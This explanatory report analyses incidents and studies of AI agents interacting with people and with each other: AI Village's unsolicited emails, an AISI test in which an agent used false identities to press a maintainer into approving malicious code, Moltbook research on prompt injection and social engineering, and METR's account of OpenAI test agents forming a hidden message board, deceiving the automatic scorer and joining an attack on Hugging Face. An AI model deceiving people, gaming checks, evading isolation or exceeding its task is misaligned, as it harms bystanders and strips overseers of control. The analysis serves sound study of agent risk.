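### Random acts of kindness

Nine months earlier, a far smaller group of agents had sent many unsolicited emails without trying to sell anything. They were part of AI Village, a public experiment by the American non-profit Sage. The experiment began in April 2025 with four agents, which had a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. Sage has changed the goal many times since, and Willison found that on 25 December 2025 it was "Do random acts of kindness."

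The agents sent thank-you emails. One running Claude wrote to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, and another running GPT-5.2 repeatedly thanked the staff of the Carpentries, an educational non-profit. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, the agents took the goal to mean "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". After two of those programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained, the agents began drafting rules about consent and built a prototype that people could opt into.

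Pike replied publicly with obscenities. Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, accepted that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but, as Gizmodo reports, defended the experiment as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. Cloud Summit's critical blog post *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI* quotes the organisers as saying that the agents had "only recently begun mass-emailing". The organisers then changed the prompt to forbid unsolicited emails and conceded that they "probably should have made this prompt change sooner".

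These emails were assigned interactions, because an agent can't be kind to people without dealing with them in some way, and Sage hadn't specified how. The emails took up recipients' time, irritated them, and did some damage to Sage's reputation. An assessor would have struggled to object to such a benign goal, and a filter for abusive language would have passed every thank-you note. The assessor would also have needed to ask how many strangers the agents could reach in a day. Willison considers MJ Rathbun's conduct significantly worse, because AI Village's agents were wasting people's time, while MJ Rathbun was trying to coerce a volunteer.

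### False identities in a government test

Another agent tried to pressure a volunteer into acting in July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies what advanced models could do if misused. AISI had given seven models a security exercise on simulated computer networks, for a total of 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they aren't 19 separate incidents.

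That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. It also sent messages and files directly to real people. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human maintainer caught the code and refused to approve it.

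One bystander was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. According to Carrier Management (2026), he came across the sabotage attempt in the last week of July and posted a warning on the project's page. Two other accounts, apparently the agent's, replied and argued in detail that he was wrong. Demir did not back down, and he assumed he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

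AISI's investigation found that no real-world harm resulted. That is reasonable if harm means damage to computers, but the incident disrupted the week Demir had meant to spend on his résumé, and GitHub had to help remove what the agent left behind. AISI also says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

AISI had switched off the model companies' filters against misuse and deliberately opened the internet connection. Errors in some prompts led agents to conclude that the exercise had no solution within its rules, although agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI can't yet say how far the main agent believed it was acting in a fictional scenario. Given these unusual conditions, the figure of 10 runs in 122 is no guide to how often agents in ordinary use would do this. The runs do show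 that an agent can use deception to pursue an assigned task without being told to deceive.

The contact was instrumental, since AISI attributes it to the agent's persistence with the exercise. It resembles the matplotlib case in that both agents needed a volunteer to approve their code, and both targeted the volunteer's judgement instead of improving or withdrawing the code. MJ Rathbun did so under its own name, so Shambaugh could at least see what he was dealing with.

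AISI had classed this as a routine evaluation, so by most definitions it was not a deployment. The safeguards were meant to keep agents from breaking out into AISI's other systems, which no agent tried to do. The agents reached people through the ordinary internet connection, which AISI had allowed so that they could download tools. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case.

The agents in these runs also wrote to each other. One left public messages on GitHub, offering to collaborate with any agent working on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

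## What do agents do when they meet other agents?

AISI's test agents left notes for each other on GitHub, a site built for people. Moltbook, the forum described in the first section, is meant only for agents. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Almost everything on it is public, so researchers have been able to download and measure what agents write to each other.

### Who is on Moltbook

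To sign an agent up, its operator gives it Moltbook's instructions. The agent registers an account and receives a key that identifies it, and the operator confirms the link between them by posting a "claim" message on X. The agent can then post, comment, vote and open communities, which Moltbook calls submolts. People are only supposed to read, but agents use the site by sending typed commands, and anyone who copies those commands can post as an agent, as a Wired reporter did in the first week. In February Moltbook added a puzzle to keep people out. It is an arithmetic problem about lobsters, written in garbled text that a language model can read faster than a person, but people can still get in by giving the puzzle to a model.

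Registration counts are a poor guide to how many agents take part. In early February the security firm Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents then registered belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, only 38,830 accounts had posted by 8 February and 18,285 had commented, although the site claimed more than two million agents that month.

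Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March and moved the forum's team into its Superintelligence Labs. The site is still running, and on 6 June it listed 2,895,874 registered agents, 206,839 of them (about 7%) as verified by a human. The main studies all use data from roughly the forum's first month, so they describe it before Meta owned it.

### Many comments, few conversations

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, analysed an archive covering 27,269 agents from 28 January to 5 February. They searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments for keywords in ten categories, and counted 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy and 19,988 of religion. Agents opened 50 religious communities. The best known, Crustafarianism, had 51 subscribers, five tenets, a lobster god and a doctrine of survival through backups of SOUL.md.

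Zhang and colleagues describe this as a society whose institutions emerged within three to five days. Keyword counts are too weak to support that claim, because a post that mentions voting adds to the governance total even if no agent follows a rule because of it. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about governments and religions, and Zhang and colleagues themselves leave open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or just reproducing that text.

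Their figures on conversation are more reliable, and they show little of it. Of 148,273 links in which one agent had replied to another, only 4.1% were reciprocal. More than half of all posts got no comment, and nearly half of the communities went inactive within an hour of their creation. About 89% of comments answered the original post instead of another comment, compared with roughly 60% on Reddit, according to *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026). That paper uses some 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first 12 days. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, found the same pattern in a third data set, with a few heavily connected accounts and little back-and-forth.

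The studies disagree on how deep threads go. Zhang and colleagues found none deeper than four levels, whereas Brach and colleagues found one with 31. The most likely reason is that Brach and colleagues fetched every post's full comment tree and so collected about six times as many comments. Very long exchanges are rare in both data sets.

A few accounts also distort the averages. The ten most active accounts in *Agents in the Wild* wrote 164,648 comments, almost half the total. One of them, WinWard, wrote 31,740, or about one every 25 seconds for nine days, far more often than OpenClaw's default timer fires. An account that comments on everything creates thousands of links that other accounts don't return, which lowers the site's reciprocity figure. The 4.1% therefore describes Moltbook's traffic better than an ordinary agent's behavior.

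The paper's own breakdown doesn't support its claim that the agents that discuss consciousness most interact least. Among agents with at least three posts, the quarter that used the most identity language had interacted with 22 other agents on average, compared with 35 for the quarter just below and 18 for the agents that used the least.

### Do agents change each other?

Agents could pick up habits from each other even if they don't engage with what the others say. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, written mostly by researchers at the University of Maryland, tested this on 290,251 posts. The researchers converted each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for posts with similar meanings, so they could measure how far apart two sets of posts are.

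They first tested whether agents learn from votes. They took an agent's posts in batches of ten, picked out the three highest-scoring and the three lowest-scoring, and checked whether the next ten posts had moved towards the best three and away from the worst three. Their measure, net progress, is the change in distance from the worst posts minus the change in distance from the best, so a positive value means the agent is adapting to what others like. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the scores among the posts and repeated the calculation. The real results centred on zero and were almost indistinguishable from the shuffled ones.

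Comments had no more effect than votes. When an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts were no closer in meaning to that post than its previous 20 had been. Comparing the agent's posts with a random post from the same day gave the same result.

No lasting leaders emerged either. The researchers ranked agents each day with PageRank, a method that gives an agent more weight if other prominent agents reply to it. A few agents stood out each day, but not the same ones from day to day. The team also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one received recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts. This test is the weakest, because a lack of replies may only mean that few agents saw the question.

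Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, found more evidence that agents behave socially. They combined ten public data sets covering 148,335 agents up to the end of February, and looked for norms in the 189 communities with at least 100 posts. Software grouped similar posts within each community, and a language model read the ten most typical posts in each group and judged whether they followed a clear convention. The model found at least one group that did in 130 of the communities (68.8%).

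They also found that agents objected when others broke those conventions. In February, a flood of posts for "minting" tokens, in which an account claims new units of a cryptocurrency by posting a short line of code, spread into communities that had nothing to do with trading. Of 886 posts discussing the flood in communities not devoted to cryptocurrency, 305 were complaints. Some complaints came from communities the flood had never reached.

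Finally, Feng and colleagues report that agents respond to rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. They took a share above one half as a sign that the upvotes had encouraged the agent to post more, and such shares were most common among popular agents. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the same pattern would appear if early posts attracted more votes for another reason, such as less competition.

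### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Data up to | Posts | Repeated posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 February | 137,485 | Kept |
| Brach and colleagues | 7 February | About 232,000 | Mostly kept |
| *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* | 8 February | 290,251 | Removed if repeated over 1,000 times |
| Feng and colleagues | 28 February | 1,044,201 | Kept; 57.2% are token posts |

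The findings conflict partly because the datasets differ. On 9 February, accounts published 356,389 token posts, 96% of everything posted that day. The Maryland data end the day before. The Maryland researchers also removed the most heavily repeated posts, while Feng and colleagues kept them. Some of the "norms" Feng and colleagues found are just the format of a token post, a pattern of identical lines of code that agents did not have to learn from each other.

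The studies also measured different things. An agent can post twice as often after a popular post without changing its subject, which would count as adaptation in *MoltNet* but not in the Maryland test. Posts within a community may resemble each other because agents with similar instructions chose the same community. The Maryland researchers followed individual agents over time, so their evidence is better for judging whether agents change each other.

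In one test, Feng and colleagues followed agents over time and compared what the agents wrote with their descriptions of themselves. The similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. The agents therefore drifted slightly from their stated personas, but that doesn't mean they drifted towards what other agents liked.

The complaints are harder to dismiss, because someone noticed the flood and objected to it. But there were only 305 complaints in a data set of over a million posts, and the timing evidence discussed earlier suggests that people intervened in many of the accounts. The best reading is that agents on Moltbook react to what is in front of them, but that this seldom affects their later posts. This could be expected of agents built to rely on patchy notes between sessions.

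### What agents pass to each other

Even a single reaction may matter to an assessor, because an agent can be harmed by following one bad instruction in a community's post, even if it hasn't absorbed the community's values.

Zhang and colleagues used pattern matching to look for attacks and found 15,915, about one for every 30 posts and comments. They classed 61.5% as attempts to misuse the software interface that agents connect through and 31.9% as social engineering, which means persuading a target to act against its interests or rules. Only 3.7% were prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a text to override those the agent already has. One post in a security forum used text that browsers don't display to instruct agents to reply with "pineapple" and their username. The replies would do no harm, but the poster could use them to identify agents that obey hidden instructions.

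The four highest-scoring posts on Moltbook were all social engineering. One urged agents to break free from "human chains". Zhang and colleagues conclude that Moltbook rewards attacks, because posts with attacks scored six times as high as others on average. That figure probably overstates the reward, because somebody was very likely inflating the scores. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, but the data set contained only 27,269 agents, and another post had published working code for casting many votes at once. Three of the top four posts also came from accounts among the ten most active commenters. Attack posts received about twice as many comments as others, and comments are harder to fake in such numbers.

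The replies give a better idea of how agents respond to such posts. About 7.5% of replies to attacks were warnings or reports, 4.9% went along with the attack, and 17% discussed it as an interesting philosophical position. The 4.9% is the most worrying figure, but it counts only what agents wrote, so it may include agents that agreed and did nothing, and miss agents that followed the instruction without replying. Using a broader measure, a study by Manik and Wang, cited by Li, Ma and colleagues, found that 18.4% of posts contained language urging readers to take some action. Much of that was presumably harmless, such as advice to try a tool.

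Most scams promoted tokens. In the nine days Zhang and colleagues studied, 136 accounts posted the same minting command a total of 2,411 times. The researchers found signs of coordination in 3,734 agents, 13.7% of the total, and infer that these agents were part of coordinated campaigns. That estimate is too high because one of the signs was an agent replying to its own posts, which 1,183 agents did and which requires no coordination. These counts don't measure how much money anyone lost.

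Agents also gave away secrets. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings from 101 agents that looked like access keys, and thousands of references to agents' private instructions. Brach and colleagues found keys, passwords and seed phrases, the lists of words that give control of a cryptocurrency wallet. These findings don't show how many of the secrets were real and still worked. Moltbook itself exposed far more than its agents did. The database that Wiz found open contained 1.5 million access keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Outsiders could change the data as well as read it. An operator could have lost control of an agent's account even if the agent had behaved perfectly. Moltbook fixed the fault within hours of hearing about it.

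Copied habits are the hardest of these to measure. Just over half of the comments in *Agents in the Wild* were exact duplicates, and one text appeared 10,637 times, but most of the duplication seems to come from automated accounts repeating themselves. The Maryland results suggest that habits spread little through conversation.

They could also spread more slowly, because companies train new models on text from the web. Brach and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Moltbook posts. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over popular misconceptions, fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training it on an equal amount of Reddit text instead lowered the score to 21.4%, so the loss seems to come mainly from training on forum posts, whether agents or people wrote them.

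### The July 2026 message board

The agents on Moltbook had a forum but made little use of each other. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents worked together, even though they had no forum and were supposed to be isolated.

OpenAI was running a security exercise called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sealed environment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. ExploitGym's designers estimate that this unintended problem affects roughly 30–40% of the target programs. Agents stuck on these exercises began looking for a way around them. All the agents downloaded software from the same internal store, which kept traces of what each had fetched. Some agents noticed the traces and worked out that others were running at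 the same time.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 left a message in the store asking for help with its exercise. Other agents found it while searching the store for their own purposes. Within a few hours, more than 50 had joined in, sending over a thousand messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". More arrived as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each.

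Agents in the same exercise had set up another such board about five hours earlier, but it got much less use. OpenAI has said that agents in training had been using unsanctioned boards since May.

On the first evening, agents sent many questions and requests. Later, most messages contained findings and ideas, largely about how to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution. Agents working on the same exercise formed teams. One agent that joined about ten hours after the first message became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. METR randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. The agents developed conventions for managing shared resources, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, but still sometimes came into conflict.

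Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing so that the rest of the group could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer, sometimes quite hard. None of the Moltbook studies found agents giving up their own goals at a stranger's request, as these agents did. The Maryland researchers could barely detect one agent's influence on another's choice of subject.

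One of the collaboration's projects grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, and at least one declined. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% quickly joined. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the board's research, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

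METR's account is unusually detailed, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes sometimes went unnoticed for a while. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The transcripts come only from agents that used the board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in the exercise never joined, and the 90% figure applies only to those that had already been taking part for hours.

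### A forum and a back channel

The obvious explanation for the contrast is that the July agents had the same problem, so an answer found by one could help hundreds, and a reply was worth waiting for. Agents on Moltbook could post and leave because nothing depended on getting an answer.

Other differences may matter as much. About 95% of the July agents ran the same research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent, while Moltbook's agents ran various models at least five months older. One researcher told METR that the July agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why they took assignments from strangers, but METR did not investigate it. Nobody has put the same agents in both settings, so nobody can say how much of the cooperation came from the shared problem and how much from training.

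The two cases also differ in how much control the operator had over contact between agents. Someone who connects an agent to Moltbook has chosen to let it meet other agents, so most of its posts there are assigned interactions. The operator can read them and can disconnect the agent. In the July case, OpenAI had decided against such contact, but the agents made it through a store meant for delivering software, so disconnecting them from every social network would not have prevented it.

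PHASEONE10841's request for help was clearly instrumental. The later messages about deceiving the scorer are harder to classify, because OpenAI would not accept a faked pass as completing an exercise. They are still closer to instrumental than to extraneous, because the agents were trying to get their assigned exercises marked as solved. The contact that did serious damage started with an agent that was stuck on its work, whereas Moltbook attracted attention because its agents appeared to socialise for no reason.

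OpenAI intended to isolate these agents from one another, but the design left them with a shared store that every agent could write to and every other agent could read. An assessor who asked in early July whether the agents could communicate with others would have heard that they were isolated, which on paper was a good reason to skip assessing interaction risk.

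## Was it the agent or the person running it?

Suppose the developer in the coding example denies telling the agent to email anyone. The reviewer's colleagues would have received the same two emails in each of three cases. If the denial is true, the agent chose to send the emails to get its fix approved, which makes them an instrumental interaction. If the developer did type "write to his colleagues", they were an assigned interaction. If the developer wrote the emails personally and signed them with the agent's name, they aren't evidence about agents.

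Attribution means working out whether the agent or the person running it decided on the act. This affects who is responsible for the act and how to classify it. If a developer gave the order, the developer is the obvious person to complain to. If the agent chose the recipients itself, there are also questions about the notes it acted on, the default files it came with and the company that trained the model. The law has its own ways of dividing responsibility, but applying them requires first establishing what happened.

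An agent may write a message that its operator decided to send. For example, an operator can order an attack with a short instruction and leave the agent to write a long message. Most of the evidence collected so far concerns who wrote the messages rather than who decided to send them.

### Reading the gaps between posts

Li's study of when Moltbook accounts posted is the best-known attempt to answer the question from outside. An agent that runs only on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while an agent prompted by a person should post in clumps separated by long silences, because people prompt when they have a free moment or an idea.

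Li measured how regularly an account posted by calculating the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts. This is the standard deviation of the gaps (roughly, how far a typical gap lies from the average) divided by the average gap. Dividing by the average allows an agent that posts hourly to be compared with one that posts daily.

If six posts are separated by gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours, the average gap is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.14 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.04. If the gaps are instead 0.2, 9, 1, 26 and 3.8 hours, the average is 8.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 9.5 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.2.

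Li treated a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1.0 as a sign of a person stepping in, and left values in between undecided. The final data covered fourteen days and 55,932 authors, but only 9,838 of them had the minimum of five posts that the test required. Of those, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% irregular and 29.9% in between. The irregular accounts therefore make up a little under 10% of all authors. For an account with exactly five posts, the label is based on only four gaps between posts, which is little evidence.

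### Irregular agents and punctual people

An agent can post irregularly without anyone prompting it. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) lists several reasons: another account mentions the agent, an outside program triggers a run, the site's posting limit makes the agent try again later, the operator's laptop shuts down, or the money for the model runs out. An agent can also check the forum and decide not to post.

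That last reason alone is enough to make the test unreliable. If an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts on a random share p of its wake-ups, its coefficient over a long period will be the square root of 1 − p. The coefficient is 0 if the agent posts every time, 0.5 if it posts three times out of four, and about 0.9 if it posts one time in five. So an agent that stays silent on more than a quarter of its wake-ups drops out of the regular class even if no person has intervened. OpenClaw's default timer fires every half hour, and at that rate it would be reasonable for an agent to stay silent most of the time.

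Unlike random silences, answering other people can push the long-run figure above 1.0. Li saw part of this problem and left comments out of the final calculation because agents often comment in reaction to something. But an agent that publishes a new post when somebody mentions it would still look irregular. The table compares four invented accounts.

| What produced the posts | Gaps in hours | Coefficient | Li's reading |
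|---|---|---|---|
| A timer, with nobody intervening | 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 | 0.04 | Autonomous |
| An operator prompting by hand | 0.2, 9, 1, 26, 3.8 | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| An agent that posts whenever others mention it | 0.1, 0.1, 12, 0.1, 7.7 | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| A script that posts text its owner wrote | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | Autonomous |

The MJ Rathbun case resembles the third row. Shambaugh, the maintainer the agent attacked, plotted its activity by time of day. In his forensic post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he concludes that the plot probably showed when American users were awake, because the agent spent so much of its activity replying to them.

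The script in the fourth row gets a perfect score even though it involves no agent. Li acknowledges that an operator could schedule prompts to imitate a heartbeat. One scheduled job would keep up a steady rhythm over dozens of posts, contrary to Li's argument that this would take sustained effort.

Li's most convincing finding shows that machine-like timing reveals little about who is in charge. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of all the comments in the first ten days, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four, which is very plausible. The precise timing is evidence that software posted the comments, and also that somebody planned to flood the site.

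### The outage that was meant to prove it

Li acknowledges that no one has a list of Moltbook posts with their true origins, so the timing test needs indirect support. Account ownership at first provided some. In the ten-day data, 28.5% of the accounts with the most irregular timing belonged to X users with no followers, compared with 18.3% of those with the most regular timing. This link almost vanished in the fourteen-day data. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), timing scored 0.04 with each of ownership and content. Li therefore relies mainly on evidence from an accident.

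On 31 January the security fault Wiz had found forced Moltbook offline. When the site came back, it had reset every agent's access, so a person had to reconnect each one. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people prompting their agents by hand noticed the restart and came back first, while owners of autonomous agents took longer to notice.

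The 36.9% differs from the 54.8% in the main result because it comes from the earlier data, where three posts were enough for a label. The early returners' 87.7% is 51 percentage points above the 36.9% and 33 above the 54.8%. The 33-point gap isn't a sound comparison, because the 87.7% also comes from the older rule and might change under the new one. A proper test would recalculate both figures in the same way.

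The length of the outage matters more. Li gives it as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. Any account that posted both before and after the outage has a gap like this in its record. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, with ten four-hour gaps plus the outage, would have a coefficient of about 1.9, so the test would classify it as human-influenced.

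Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second, but doesn't mention removing the gap left by the outage. If that gap stayed in, accounts that came back afterward would almost certainly look irregular because the site had been down, and the 87.7% would be very weak evidence about their owners. Anyone could check this by classifying the same accounts using only their posts from before the outage.

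The artefact would also explain a rise in regular accounts that seems to contradict the validation. Li found that their share was lowest before the outage, at 9.2%, and highest after the restart, at 47.9%, which is surprising if human-run agents came back first. Both findings could be true if the rise came after the first six hours, and Li attributes it to newly registered agents. But new agents also have no 68-hour gap in their records, which could itself make them look more regular. Li also notes that accounts look less regular the longer they are observed, so an agent could change class without any change in how it runs.

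Even if the figures were reliable, an agent's early return would show only that it had an attentive operator. The operator could reconnect it within minutes and then leave it running on its timer for a week. Li says in a note that the study was done under extreme time pressure, with heavy use of AI tools, and that errors may remain. The idea behind the test is reasonable, but the outage doesn't validate it.

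### Who started the famous posts

Li used the same labels to trace six themes that had made headlines. For each theme, Li found the first post or comment containing certain keywords and checked how its author's timing had been classified. Consciousness, the lobster religion and cryptocurrency promotion began with irregular accounts, and hostility to humans began with an account in the middle category. The accounts that first wrote about "my human" and about secret languages had posted too little to classify.

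None of the six began with a regular account, which Li counts as evidence that people were behind them. But only four of the authors were classified, and 26.5% of all classified accounts in that data were regular. If four classified accounts were picked at random, none would be regular about 29% of the time.

The keywords are also broad: those for consciousness include "existence" and "awareness", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in computing and neuroscience. Li thought it read like careful human writing. Its author was apparently Dominus, an account Lewis examined with more precise timestamps. On the same night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. No one could have typed it that quickly, though someone might have told Dominus to comment on several threads.

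Li also argued that hostile posts depended on human effort, because they fell from 0.43% of posts before the outage to 0.14% afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that human-run accounts came back first, since their hostile posts should have come back with them. Promotional posts did come back, rising from 20.1% to 28.0%.

The best evidence for human involvement comes from checking the sources of screenshots rather than from timing. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on Moltbook. There is also persuasive evidence that the phrase "my human" came from the platform rather than from the agents or their operators. Moltbook's instruction file suggested that agents share something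 they had helped their human with that day.

Li also estimates that a human prompt's influence on a conversation halves with every 0.65 levels of replies, but Li mainly measured message length. In threads started by irregular accounts, messages shrank from 108 words in the opening post to 19 two levels down. In threads started by regular accounts, they shrank from 113 to 22. Replies are shorter than opening posts whichever kind of account starts the thread, so the drop in length doesn't show human influence fading.

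### Later methods disagree too

In April, *Form Without Function* measured the gaps between actions for the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of its data, and 99 were irregular. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest account had acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The test isn't identical to Li's, since it includes comments and counts an account as irregular from 0.7 upwards. Still, the paper interprets these irregular accounts as plainly automated.

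*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) tried two timing methods on the same 10,659 agents, each matched to its owner. Li's threshold marked 20.1% of them as human-influenced, while a test that required at least three of four suspicious timing patterns marked 8.8%. The choice of method made little difference to the paper's main finding, which held up when it left out the suspect agents. But the disagreement is a problem for anyone trying to classify a particular agent, because the result may depend on the method.

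By August, researchers were drawing opposite conclusions from very fast bursts of posts. Lewis argues that they rule out a human puppeteer. One account in that study, eudaemon_0, twice published a pair of long comments within a few thousandths of a second. Moltbook once suspended this account for failing the check meant to keep people out. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) counts three posts less than a second apart as a sign that an account is a "puppet". Using this and three other signs, it classes 66.1% of 174,458 agents as puppets.

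Both are right that software produced the bursts. But a burst doesn't show whether the software was an agent choosing what to answer or a script following its owner's orders, so the evidence can't justify the term "puppet". *Behind the Prompt* (2026) more cautiously concludes that no method can attribute an individual post to an agent or a person, although account data can still separate groups of accounts. That seems right for public posts when there is no other evidence.

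Researchers could at least measure how often these tests are wrong. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a team ran its own agents on Moltbook for a week, on a 20-minute schedule, with instructions to answer comments in every session. Someone restarted failed sessions by hand. Such a team can know whether a timer or a person started each session, and could run every proposed test on the resulting posts. It could also have someone dictate a few posts to see whether any test detects them.

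### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh had only one article to explain and had much better evidence. In the follow-up post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he estimates a 75% chance that MJ Rathbun wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent.

For the 75%, he points to the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity and to how quickly it researched and published posts of about a thousand words. The article contained invented facts and read like AI prose, whereas the operator's later statement rambled and had spelling mistakes. The operator's statement also had curly apostrophes, as if pasted from a word processor, while the agent's were straight. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling. It also left the article up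 after apologising, as if nobody was supervising it.

In support of the 20% scenario, Shambaugh notes that the operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward and may have made up the whole account, including the persona file. The operator could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours. The motive might have been attention or money, since somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh thinks this was probably done by opportunists with no connection to the agent.

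The 5% is based on the lack of any known earlier case of an agent doing this, and on Li's study. Shambaugh cites the study as estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook, but adds that it isn't clear whether this means posing as bots or just prompting them. The 54% is even weaker evidence than that suggests, because it is the share of accounts with irregular timing among the minority whose timing could be measured.

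The odds are one person's judgement, and the evidence supports some better than others. The speed, the invented facts, the prose style and the apostrophes are strong evidence against a human author, but they are hardly evidence against an operator who sent one line in the seventh hour and let the agent do the rest. Rating an agent acting alone (75%) above a directed attack (20%) therefore depends mostly on the operator's word, the apology, and comments in which the agent said that guidance had come only afterwards. In one of those comments the agent also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against relying on that comment. The agent acting alone is still the most likely explanation, but odds of nearly four to one over a directed attack seem a little high.

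Within the 75%, Shambaugh considers whether the operator wrote the combative persona or the agent developed it through its own edits. Misspelled lines suggest a person wrote them, while smoother ones suggest a model, though those could also come from OpenClaw's stock personality prompt. He settles on a mixture of the operator's writing and the agent's edits.

### Does it matter who did it?

Shambaugh thinks people worry too much about whether the agent or its operator was responsible. If the operator ordered the attack, anyone can now produce personal harassment with little effort and without being traced. If the agent acted alone, software attacked a person for obstructing it. He says the difference interests safety researchers but changes little for everyone else. If an agent can drift into such behaviour, someone could also easily cause it on purpose.

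He is right about the harm. His reputation was at risk as soon as the article was published, and he would have spent the same hours replying to it whether the agent or the person running it was responsible. The remedy he calls for, a way to trace agents to their operators, would also help in either case.

Other remedies depend on the answer. Requiring approval before publication would probably have stopped the article if the agent acted alone, because somebody would have had to read it first, but an operator who wanted the article would have approved it. Attribution also matters for predicting what other agents will do. An attack by an unsupervised agent is a reason to worry about other agents with similar files and the same freedom, while an attack that someone ordered is mainly evidence about that person. Shambaugh evidently cares about this too, since he appealed for the history of the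 agent's persona file.

The difference between the two scenarios matters less for judging the operator than it may seem. The operator says they left the replies to the agent and didn't read the article before it was published. Because they chose not to know what the agent was doing, they deserve little credit even if they didn't order it.

### Records that would settle it

Outsiders have seen only the MJ Rathbun activity that GitHub shows. The most useful missing record is the session log, with a timestamped entry for every message from the operator, every run started by a timer and every command the model returned. It would show whether the operator ordered the attack on Shambaugh. Dated copies of the persona file and the checklist would show who added "Don't stand down" and when.

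The operator keeps these files and can edit them, so a log the operator releases after a scandal is weaker evidence than one somebody else has held since the start. The companies that supply the models receive the text of each request and could confirm parts of a log. But MJ Rathbun's operator had switched between several companies, so each could confirm only the requests it had received.

Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. This is a good way to catch impostors, but it proves only that the person controls the account now. In Moltbook's first days, even controlling an account was weak evidence of running the agent, because the exposed database let outsiders post as any agent.

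Good records make a difference. METR's investigators could read the reasoning that the agents on OpenAI's July message board wrote before joining the attack on Hugging Face, so the investigators didn't have to guess from the timing of messages.

Some cases would remain unclear even with a complete log. MJ Rathbun's log would presumably include the operator's instruction to respond without asking, which was sent about an earlier comment. Whether that instruction permitted everything the agent later wrote to its critics depends on what the operator meant or should have foreseen.

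## Do scales of agent autonomy register social behaviour?

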